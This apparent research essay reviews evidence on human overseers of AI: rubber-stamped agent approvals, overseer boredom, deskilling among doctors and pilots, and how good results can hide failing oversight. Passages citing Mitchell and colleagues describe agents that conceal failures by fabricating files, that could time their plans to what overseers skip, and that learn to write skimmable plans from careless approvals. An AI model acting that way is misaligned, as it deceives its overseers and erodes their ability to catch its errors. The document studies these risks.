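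The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Anthropic does not report whether they could have recognised the command as dangerous if asked directly, so it is unclear how many were disengaged and how many lacked the knowledge. The company was also arguing for a product that replaces human approval. Its results are evidence of how people click through prompts in a test, but a developer guarding her own production database might do much better. In March, Anthropic had warned against using auto mode as a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

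Some users openly stop approving actions. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts. This may be reckless, but the settings show that no human approved the actions. A user who approves 200 prompts without reading them gives the agent almost as much freedom, but leaves a record of 200 approvals that looks like human review.

Overseers who are careful in one part of the job may not be careful in another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully checked all or most of the agent's code, 61% reported that they often let some kind of agent action through with little scrutiny. An agent can delete data or read a password without leaving a trace in the code it delivers, so a manager who sees only thorough code reviews could easily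 overestimate how well the developer is supervising the agent.

Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. Perhaps they used agents more, and so had heard of more problems and grown more used to approval prompts. The survey relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own behaviour and cannot establish the cause, but it gives little support to the idea that awareness of risk is enough to keep people attentive.

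People can oversee an agent well while approving fewer of its steps individually. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users allowed automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. The interruptions suggest that at least some of these users had moved from approving each step to monitoring the agent and intervening.

After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment in which 36 participants supervised a coding agent while completing Python programming tasks with it. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a fault that made the automated checks fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that the checks missed. The researchers tracked participants' gaze, heart signals and on-screen actions.

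Participants readily found the faults when a check failed, but they often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Many ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some saw evidence of it and misread it. Misreading evidence looks more like a limit of skill than a lack of engagement. Running generic checks is closer to disengagement, and a supervisor would struggle to spot it because a log of generic checks looks much like a log of the right ones.

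### Eight tutors over a semester

Most of this evidence comes from single sessions, where boredom has little time to build up. But Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors for three months. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to review at least five anonymised conversations a week between the course's 159 students and its AI learning assistant, and write feedback on the assistant's behaviour.

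The tutors called the oversight task tedious and compared it to a chore, even though they found the demands manageable and had plenty of freedom in how they worked. One reached the point of not wanting to read any more. Another said that the task was time-consuming "for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students. The task came up less and less at the weekly meetings as the semester went on.

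For most of the semester, the tutors were also right to doubt that their feedback changed anything. The lecturer wanted to assess the quality of the feedback before it affected students, so the team used it to revise the assistant's instructions only once, in week nine. This was a sensible precaution, but the tutors spent two months correcting the assistant without seeing it change in response.

In the same week, Faas and colleagues changed the software so that tutors could choose which conversations to review, share interesting ones with each other and send messages to students. Choosing their own conversations made the work more stimulating, and sharing them created some sense of community. Letting tutors choose could also weaken oversight if the dull conversations they skip contain errors too. The study did not measure this risk.

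The tutors still had doubts after the changes. Faas and colleagues conclude that better software cannot make up for the problem when an overseer's corrections don't affect what the system does next. The study did not count missed errors, so it cannot show that boredom made anyone catch fewer of them. It does suggest a cause of disengagement other than trusting the AI too much. The tutors saw the assistant make mistakes but had little reason to believe that pointing them out would help.

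## Loss of skill through reliance on assistance

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. A disengaged overseer can return to careful checking as soon as she has a reason to, but a deskilled one has to practice before she can check competently again. The supervisor who no longer connects a painkiller with a patient's kidneys lost his skill by moving into management. AI could deskill people who stay in their jobs if it takes over the part of the work that kept them in practice.

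Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, reviews other ways AI might weaken doctors' abilities, including automation bias and work that shrinks to approving the software's output. Both also give doctors less practice, which can lead to deskilling later.

A trainee who has AI help from her first day may never learn the skill, which some researchers call "never-skilling". A poor result on a test without AI is therefore evidence of deskilling only if the person used to do better.

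A poor result can also reflect a temporary drop in performance. A doctor used to a system that marks polyps may search less actively on her first day without it and recover within a week. Deskilling should last longer, but the two are hard to distinguish because every unaided case is also practice. To tell them apart, researchers would need to measure the same people before they used the system and several times after they stopped.

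### Why nobody notices

An overseer who has lost skill can still be alert, healthy and hard-working, and so show no signs of fatigue or impairment. Good results from her work with the AI can also hide the loss, and if the system is rarely off, years may pass before anyone sees her work alone.

An overseer may not know that she has lost skill. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary, the pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but their performance on every manoeuvre was below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate.

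### Nineteen doctors in Poland

In late 2021, four endoscopy centres in Poland introduced an AI detection system for colonoscopy. The centres were in a randomised trial, so the system came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied the days without AI to see how well the doctors worked alone once they were used to having help.

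The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. The study compared 795 unaided procedures from about the three months before the system arrived with 648 from the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, but its size is uncertain.

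The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per procedure as before (0.063, compared with 0.062). These are the growths of most concern, so the adenomas they missed may have been mostly less dangerous ones. But advanced adenomas were too rare for the study to rule out a modest change in how many were found.

A clinic could easily have overlooked this fall. In the months after the system was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with AI and 22.4% without it. A manager who compared only those two figures would probably conclude that AI was helping, although the gap could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.2 by a rough calculation). Only the earlier figure of 28.4% suggests a problem. Budzyń and colleagues add that randomised trials may overstate the benefit of AI if the doctors in the unaided group have already come to rely on it.

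### Other explanations for the fall

Patients examined without AI after its introduction were slightly younger than those examined before it, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and more of them were men. Younger people have fewer adenomas and men have more, so these differences partly cancel out, and adjusting for both barely changed the result. But the reason for the examination was missing from the records in more than a third of cases, so the groups may have differed in ways the analysis could not correct.

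The doctors may also have been busier. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterward, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told Science Media Centre España that the extra work could have left doctors more tired or with less time. This is plausible, because detection fell late in each half-day session in Wuhan.

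However, the number of procedures rose mainly because Poland had suspended its national screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The study counted only diagnostic procedures, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than that count did. The study also lacked data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the scope, which might have shown whether they were rushing.

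All four centres introduced AI within three weeks of each other, so anything else that changed that winter could look like an effect of AI. A comparison group without AI would have shown whether detection was falling anyway. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for other reasons, but that experience also makes it less likely that the doctors lost a skill they had practised for decades.

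Whether doctors examined a patient with or without AI depended on the date, so they could not have reserved the system for the patients most likely to have polyps. Such selection would have been a serious flaw if each doctor had switched the system on at will.

The detection rate in patients examined with AI was also lower than the original 28.4%, although the difference was not statistically significant. Deskilling could explain this, since a doctor who searches less thoroughly shows the AI less of the bowel. But a change in patients or workload would also have lowered detection with and without AI, so the result doesn't show which explanation is correct.

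The fall was also uneven. The five female doctors' rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be chance. Groups with an unusually high rate in one period tend to fall back towards the average in the next, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may explain the large falls at the two centres that started highest. It would not explain the overall fall unless the overall rate was unusually high in the earlier period. One doctor who performs colonoscopies told The Hospitalist that his rate could vary by 8% or more by chance in such a small sample.

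Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without AI, but that sounds more like disengagement than loss of skill. They also cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI. A doctor who has stopped searching the edges of the screen may still recognise any adenoma she looks at.

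### Thirteen doctors in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no clear deskilling in a larger, prospective trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors at three clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

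The trial used a different measure, PDR-5, which is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. No laboratory has to confirm the type of polyp, so PDR-5 is quick to record. It also includes serrated polyps, which can lead to cancer too and which the Polish study mostly left out. But it depends on the doctor's estimate of size, made by comparing the polyp with an instrument, and it leaves out the smallest polyps. If the Polish doctors missed mainly tiny adenomas, their PDR-5 might not have fallen.

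Among the experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Three of the six did better at the end than at the start, and the other three did worse. The inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it.

That last figure mostly reflects which doctors performed the procedures, rather than what they had learned from the AI. Those who had found few polyps at the start performed only 14 to 25 procedures each in the final phase, while most of the others performed around 100. Once the analysis accounted for differences between doctors, the improvement disappeared.

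The table compares unaided work before and after AI in the two studies. An odds ratio below 1 means doctors were less likely to find something afterwards. The last row is a rough calculation that ignores similarities between patients of the same doctor.

| | Poland | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Unaided procedures, before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,075 and 1,045 | 678 and 476 |
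| Timing of the second measurement | AI still in use on other days | AI removed | AI removed |
| Measure | Adenoma detection rate | PDR-5 | PDR-5 |
| Rate, before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | 28.3% and 27.2% | 31.9% and 36.3% |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.70 (0.55–0.90) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |
| Chance of detecting a true six-point fall | about 75% | about 90% | about 60% |

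Pedersen and colleagues designed their trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35%, and later enlarged it to raise that chance to 87%. Both figures apply only when the two groups of doctors are combined, but the main results are separate for each group. The experienced group was still large enough to make a lasting fall of six points unlikely, though a fall of up to about five points remains possible.

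The two results conflict less than they appear to. The difference between the Polish odds ratio and the one for experienced Norwegian doctors is of borderline statistical significance (p ≈ 0.08 by a rough calculation). The Polish doctors were also switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may cause a decline that disappears once doctors stop using it. An average over a doctor's last hundred or so procedures could easily hide a dip that lasted only for the first ten of them.

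The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have relied on the AI too little to become dependent on it. It did not improve their detection, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing.

Neither study had a comparison group of doctors who never used AI. This matters most for the inexperienced Norwegian doctors, who had more than a year of further practice before the final phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, cited by Pedersen and colleagues, also found no decline in unaided detection after AI was introduced, but it too lacked such a comparison group. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the Okumura study, calls its result a reassuring signal.

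The Polish and Norwegian studies make a short-lived dip among experienced doctors plausible, but they provide no good evidence of lasting deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating. A better trial would introduce AI at randomly chosen centres first and measure unaided detection at all centres.

Even a temporary drop in skill matters if an overseer has to take over without warning. A colonoscopy clinic whose AI breaks down can usually give its doctors time to readjust, but an airline pilot may have only seconds.

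### Pilots' hands and minds

Airline pilots have relied on conventional automation for decades, and researchers can test them safely in simulators. Flying skills do not all fade at the same rate. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they were much worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the flight.

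In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) looked for the same pattern in pilots who flew regularly with automation. They tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours. Only two said they at least sometimes practised without the autopilot or the flight director, which shows a pilot what control movements to make.

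The pilots' hand-flying skills held up fairly well. Flying without either aid, they strayed off course on only one of 48 arrival segments. They had more trouble with speed, especially in a missed approach, when a pilot breaks off a landing and climbs away. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they missed 38% of their speed targets during this manoeuvre.

The pilots did worse when they had to navigate with radio beacons instead of the flight management computer, which normally follows the programmed route for them. All had trained with beacons, but none still practised using them. Fifteen of the 16 made at least one significant error. Four did not set the final approach course printed on their chart, seven misjudged the point for breaking off the landing, and three descended below the minimum permitted altitude.

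These errors came from failing to check the chart, work out where the aircraft was and decide what had to happen next. They had little to do with operating the equipment, since 15 pilots tuned the beacon correctly.

Casner and colleagues also disabled the warnings for instrument failures without telling the pilots. When an altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half of the 16 did so at least four times.

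The researchers also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow the automation closely keep their navigation skills in practice, while those who let their minds wander gradually lose them. But the pilots reported their thoughts during the same sessions in which they made the errors, so some errors may have come from distraction rather than lost skill. The study also had no record of how well each pilot had navigated years earlier.

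More precise measurements show that hand-flying skills fade as well. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) had 57 pilots fly an approach by hand. Seven of the 27 long-haul captains went outside the limits for a pilot's licence test, compared with two of the 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had made an average of 3.4 landings in the previous month, and the first officers 16.6. But the captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much larger aircraft.

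In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) separated some of these factors by testing 126 captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Fleet type predicted precision best, and long-haul pilots were less precise. Recent practice mattered more than total flying experience or time since flight school. Casner and colleagues had counted only large deviations, so they could have missed smaller losses of precision.

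*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) addressed a related question but did not repeat Casner's experiment. It compared eight pilots who were flying regularly with eight who had not flown for 6 to 12 months and eight who had not flown for 12 to 24 months. Gathering information, combining it and making estimates appeared more vulnerable than planning or communicating. Knowledge of how the flight computers and autopilot work also seemed more prone to fade than other knowledge. The groups were small, and the study provides little evidence about people who work with automation every day, because the pilots in the last two groups had stopped flying.

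All of these pilots used conventional automation, but someone supervising an AI agent faces a problem similar to that of the pilots navigating by beacon. She has to know how far the agent has got, what should happen next and whether its latest report makes sense. The pilot studies suggest that this ability needs regular practice, but they don't show how quickly she would lose it.

### Skills that people can afford to lose

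People have given up many skills to machines without much harm. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) compare AI with calculators and autopilots in a letter about the Polish study that shares its title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They call the change "skill reallocation". A doctor who can rely on AI to spot polyps might pay more attention to exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. Her patients could then be better off even though she would detect fewer polyps unaided.

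This argument is reasonable, but the Polish figures don't show such a benefit. If the doctors had used their spare attention well, detection with AI should have risen above the old unaided rate of 28.4%, but it was 25.3%. Detection is only one measure of a good colonoscopy, though, and three months may be too short for doctors to change how they work.

Van de Sande and colleagues say reallocation becomes unsafe when hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need if the automation is absent, degraded or misleading. The loss of a skill may not matter much when a system is plainly absent, because a clinic can postpone a routine colonoscopy until the software works again or send the patient to a doctor who has stayed in practice.

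Pilots cannot postpone a flight when the automation hands over control in the air. In 2009, the automation on Air France flight 447 handed control to the crew over the Atlantic after an airspeed sensor gave faulty readings, and the aircraft stalled and crashed. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* notes that the accident report listed a lack of training in manual flying at high altitude among the contributing causes. The crew may therefore never have learned the skill, but a crew that had forgotten it would have been in the same danger.

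A misleading system gives no signal that anyone needs to take over. If an AI fails to mark a polyp, the patient depends on the doctor to see it. An overseer must therefore keep every skill she needs to recognise the system's errors, or to take over before someone else can help.

An overseer must keep the skills needed to catch the AI's errors but can let others go. A physician who reviews AI drafts doesn't need to be able to write an elegant letter from scratch, but she must remember which painkillers are dangerous for a patient with kidney disease. Similarly, someone using a calculator needs a rough idea of the answer to notice a misplaced decimal point.

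It can be hard to tell which skills belong in which group. An airline might reasonably decide that its pilots no longer need to navigate by radio beacon, provided they have another backup. But beacon navigation also made pilots keep track of where they were and what came next, which they must do to notice when the flight computer is following the wrong route. If the airline drops beacon navigation, it has to find another way to keep its pilots in practice at tracking their position and route.

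An organisation may also decide that a system is now so reliable that nobody needs to be able to check it. That may sometimes be right, but the organisation should then stop counting the person who approves the output as a safeguard.

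## Whether a hidden failure matters when results stay good

A patient wants her cancer found, and if software makes up for a radiologist's bad night, she may not mind that it also kept his colleagues from noticing. The argument that masking is harmless starts from this attitude. It holds that oversight exists to produce good outcomes and that assistance keeps outcomes good when overseers are tired or ill, so an overseer's condition matters little and nobody loses much if it stays hidden.

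Masking might even be welcome. Overseers were tired and ill long before AI, and patients were harmed as a result. If a hospital refused useful software because it conceals fatigue, it would be letting patients come to harm so that managers could see which doctors were tired. The software could also let an ageing doctor work safely for longer, without tests she might find humiliating.

### The Swedish mammography trial

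The argument's best support is a Swedish breast screening trial of about 106,000 women, half of whom had AI-supported screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the group without AI. In the AI group, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest.

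Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were slightly rarer with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76). That difference could be due to chance, but the confidence interval rules out an increase of more than 18% with AI.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, found that AI also cut the number of readings by radiologists by 44%. One could argue that the remaining reader's competence matters little if patients do at least as well with so many fewer readings.

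The trial did not test that conclusion. Its planned outcomes covered cancers, recalls, false alarms, workload and cost, but not the radiologists' alertness, their unaided skill or the share of the AI's errors they caught. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read, so sessions with tired readers should have fallen about equally on both groups. This makes the comparison fair but doesn't show how the AI group would have done if all its readers had been tired.

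Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said her team is still studying how AI affects the radiologists' performance, according to Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. The team plans to run the same AI on the mammograms from the group screened without it, which would let it compare how radiologists read mammograms of similar risk with and without AI.

The earlier analysis already gives some idea of where the readers mattered.

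| AI risk score | Mammograms | Radiologists reading each | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

If the radiologists had cleared every mammogram with a score of 1 to 7 without looking, screening would have found 238 cancers instead of 244. The detection rate would have fallen from 6.1 to about 6.0 per 1,000 women, still well above the 5.1 in the group without AI. Even if they had cleared every mammogram scoring below 10, screening would have found 208 cancers, compared with 203 in the almost equally large group without AI. The good overall result is therefore very weak evidence that anyone read those mammograms carefully.

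The radiologists' competence did matter for the mammograms that scored 10. They recalled 416 of these 2,875 women for further tests, and 208 of those recalled had cancer. If the radiologists had been too impaired to judge, the clinic would have had to recall thousands of healthy women or risk missing many of the cancers. So the trial supports the argument for most of the mammograms, but not for the 7% that contained most of the cancers.

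### Cases the system gets wrong

An average mostly reflects the cases the system gets right, but the overseer is there to catch its mistakes. In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues had ten breast-screening readers from England's National Health Service (NHS) examine 60 mammograms, first alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% when working alone to 39% with the AI.

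A loss of this size could easily go unnoticed in a good average. If an AI misses one cancer in ten, a fall from 71% to 39% on those cancers lowers overall detection by only 3.2 percentage points. A rise of 11 points on the other nine would give a net gain of 6.7 points, the same as in the Swedish trial. We can't tell from the published averages whether the Swedish readers got worse at finding the cancers the AI missed.

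Taib and colleagues' experiment was small, and they deliberately included many AI errors. The readers may also have become more reluctant to recall anyone with AI, since they recalled fewer of the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers want vendors to tune their systems to miss fewer cancers, because readers seem better at dismissing false alarms than at finding cancers the AI misses.

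Readers do not always defer to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader saw a first opinion from either an AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI than if it came from a person.

A defender of the argument can reply that patients need as many cancers found as possible, whichever ones they are. This is a good reply for breast screening, because the Swedish researchers followed the women for two years and found that radiologists with AI missed no more cancers than radiologists without it. Gommers has argued, in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), that wrong advice is a relatively low risk because AI can read mammograms as well as radiologists do.

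The reply is weaker where a rare error does far more harm than an ordinary one. Suppose an AI agent saves a company an hour on each of 10,000 tasks, then deletes its customer database on the next. The agent's average result is still excellent, but the company employed an overseer mainly to prevent errors like that deletion.

The reply also assumes that someone is measuring the results. Hundreds of US hospitals used a commercial system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. A later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the system missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge how often the system was wrong overall. A hospital can therefore believe its results are good simply because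 no one has noticed a problem.

### When the system and the person fail together

Suppose an AI errs in 1% of cases. Its overseer catches 80% of the errors when she is fit and 20% when she is not, and she is unfit for 10% of her cases. With these rates fixed, how often she misses an error depends on how many of the errors fall in cases she handles while unfit. She misses an error in 0.26% of all cases if the errors are spread evenly, 0.5% if half of them fall in those cases, and 0.8% if all of them do.

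Difficult cases are one reason errors might coincide. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, selected 758 old mammograms from a Stockholm hospital, half of them from women with cancer. Three radiologists shared the reading, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. With AI, they dropped a correct suspicion of cancer 57 times. They had originally rated 54 of those suspicions only 3 on a five-point scale, and none a 5. Some of these reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, since radiologists don't always rate the same mammogram the same way twice. But the pattern suggests that wrong advice does the most damage when the person is already unsure.

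Unfamiliar situations could have a similar effect. Mitchell and colleagues argue that automation leaves people least prepared for the rare events in which oversight matters most. They also suggest that an AI agent could learn what its overseer is unlikely to inspect and choose its plans, explanations or timing accordingly. Its failures would then coincide with her lapses more often than chance would explain. They cite evidence that agents sometimes conceal failures, for instance by fabricating files, but no evidence that any agent has timed its behaviour to an overseer's fatigue.

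The best reply to the objection is that many failures are unrelated. If a screening system breaks down on one day in 1,000, and the radiologist is dangerously tired on one day in 20, both should happen on the same day about once in 55 years. A hospital could reasonably accept that risk.

The calculation assumes that the radiologist recovers between bad days. A doctor who has dementia, or who has lost the skill altogether, is unfit every day, so she will be unfit when the system first breaks down, on average within three years. Masking makes this more likely because colleagues are less likely to notice her decline before then.

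### Who answers for the decision

Even a very good screening programme will harm some patients, and they may want someone to explain what happened. Lång and colleagues describe the radiologist's final say over recalls as a practical way to meet legal requirements, because the law on AI reading alone is still uncertain. But a radiologist can sign for a decision she didn't examine, or is no longer able to examine, and then be blamed for it without being able to explain it.

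*Augmentation or erosion?* cites an opinion article by Daniel Sokol, who reports that the body handling negligence claims against the NHS in England has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Sokol advises doctors to have a reason for following an AI recommendation beyond the fact that the AI made it. A doctor who has lost enough competence will not have such a reason, even if her results are good.

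One answer is that someone other than the overseer should be responsible for the AI's safety. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) argues that requiring doctors to approve AI output shifts this responsibility from developers to doctors. In one example, an AI flags a thyroid lump that a specialist considers a harmless cyst. If she accepts the warning, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and may be liable if the AI was right. A developer or hospital could instead take responsibility for the system's decisions, investigate its errors and compensate patients.

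This reply is a strong argument for automating the decision openly, but it gives a hospital no reason to keep a doctor's name on work she isn't really checking.

AI may be ready to make some decisions without a specialist checking them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which an AI system screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist rereading the images. It detected the disease in 87.2% of those who had it and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who didn't. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in another Swedish breast-screening trial, AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as standard reading (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04).

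Mammograms with low risk scores are an obvious candidate for reading by software alone. At 50 mammograms an hour, the pace that Lång and colleagues assume, radiologists spent about 100 hours on the low-scoring mammograms for each cancer they found. A health service short of radiologists might decide that those hours would do more good elsewhere. It would then have to tell women that only software had read their mammograms, monitor the software's misses itself, and find another way to respond to women who report a lump. Self-reported symptoms accounted for 114 of the 440 recalls among mammograms that scored below 10, and software that analyzes only the image would not take those symptoms into account.

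### Careless approvals as training signals

The argument from good results also assumes that an overseer's carelessness has no effect on the system. Mitchell and colleagues describe how this carelessness might make an AI agent harder to oversee over time.

In the proposed feedback loop, developers train the agent on careless approvals, so it learns to produce plans that are easy to skim. Users of the next version then approve plans even more carelessly.

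This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever the developer measures approval but wants correct actions that someone has properly checked. The approval rate could even rise as oversight got worse, which would make the product look better.

The loop is an untested hypothesis. It requires overseers who still reject some plans, but for the wrong reasons, such as a plan's length or stated doubts. Tired overseers aren't enough, because someone who approves everything gives the developer no reason to favour one style of plan over another. Her approvals add noise but don't push the system in any direction.

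There is some indirect support for that. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted AI models that agreed with them more, but it studied conversations, not tired people approving an agent's actions. Developers are also turning to feedback from other AI systems, which would weaken this loop because human approvals would count for less. Mitchell and colleagues see the same trend as a reason to doubt that human feedback will keep correcting the models.

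A developer could test the hypothesis by training one copy of an agent on approvals from the start of users' sessions and another on approvals from the end. Rested reviewers would then look for errors in both agents' plans without knowing which agent wrote each plan. If the loop is real, they should miss more errors in the second agent's plans. As a simpler check for agents already in use, Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether the agents' output becomes more confident or easier to skim as users show signs of fatigue.

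### Two standards of success

Whether results are good depends on what they are compared with. Schlicker and colleagues propose that human oversight may count as successful if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or if they do no worse than the person alone. In their heart-sound experiment, participants did not do better than the AI alone while it was reliable, and they did worse than they would have without it once it became unreliable.

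The two standards can easily lead to different conclusions. In this invented example, a clinic uses AI for two tasks and counts the correct answers in 100 cases of each.

| Task | AI alone | Doctor alone | Doctor with AI | Better than the AI alone? | No worse than the doctor alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin photographs | 95 | 80 | 90 | No | Yes |
| Chest X-rays | 70 | 90 | 80 | Yes | No |

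With skin photographs, the doctor overturns too many of the AI's correct answers, so patients would do better on average without her. With chest X-rays, the AI misleads her, and patients would do better without the AI. The first standard tests whether including the person improves results, and the second tests whether including the AI does. A clinic that used only one standard could approve an arrangement that would work better without the doctor or without the AI.

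The Swedish trial used the second standard, comparing radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not. The AI-supported group met that standard comfortably. But the trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so it could not show how much the radiologists added, which is what the first standard measures. The first standard is also hard to apply when a system rarely errs, because even a skilled overseer then changes the joint error rate very little.

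The verdict can also depend on which errors matter most, as Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' results show. The AI alone flagged 69% of the cancers, the radiologists alone 84%, and the radiologists with AI 78%. The AI alone correctly cleared 96% of the healthy women, the radiologists alone 67%, and the radiologists with AI 85%. The radiologists with AI therefore missed more cancers than the radiologists alone but raised fewer false alarms. Compared with the AI alone, they missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms.

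Another weakness of the second standard is that it gets easier to pass as the overseer's competence falls. Suppose the doctor who reads chest X-rays gets so out of practice that she would now get only 75 of 100 cases right alone, and 78 with AI. Her patients are worse off than before, when she got 80 right with AI. But 78 is better than both the AI's 70 and her own 75, so an arrangement that used to fail the second standard now passes both standards. To avoid this, the clinic has to compare her assisted results with what she could do alone when she was rested and in practice, which it can only do if it measured that before she came to rely on the AI.

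## Watching the overseer: self-reports, colleagues, response checks and sensors

Measuring an overseer's unaided work takes time, and the result can be out of date by her next night shift. Organisations can also watch the overseer herself by asking how she feels, seating a colleague beside her, checking whether she responds to signals, or using sensors to monitor her eyes, heart or brain.

These methods show different things about the overseer, and only some come close to proving competence. The table lists them roughly in order of how much we learn when the overseer passes.

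| Check | What a pass shows | Who could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| A pedal stays pressed | Someone is present | A driver who has collapsed |
| The person presses a button at a signal | She can respond | A drowsy driver who presses from habit |
| A camera finds her eyes open | She is probably awake | Someone staring at the screen without reading |
| She reacts quickly in a short test | She is alert during the test | A rested person who has lost the skill |
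| She talks sensibly with a colleague about the work | She is alert and knows something about the job | An expert who has stopped checking the output |

The table omits self-reports because their value as evidence depends on whether the overseer can judge her own condition and is willing to admit it.

### Asking a tired person

Researchers usually measure sleepiness by asking people to rate it, often on the nine-point Karolinska scale. *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation*, a research review, reports that ratings rise the longer people stay awake, both in laboratories and among hospital doctors after night shifts. So tired people generally know they are tired. A manager also needs to know how much a tired person's work has suffered, which is harder to judge.

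In *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements* (2025), Sundelin, Jemstedt and colleagues kept 91 healthy adults awake all night in a laboratory while another 91 slept at home. The next day everyone took five short smartphone tests of attention, arithmetic, memory and mental control. They repeated the tests twice that day and rated their own performance after each test.

As a group, the sleep-deprived participants recognised that they were doing worse, and 51% of their self-ratings were at or above the overall median, compared with 68% in the rested group. But individuals were poor judges of where they stood, even when rested. Rested participants placed themselves on the correct side of the median 59% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%, so sleep loss could do little further damage. The sleep-deprived participants were correct 55% of the time.

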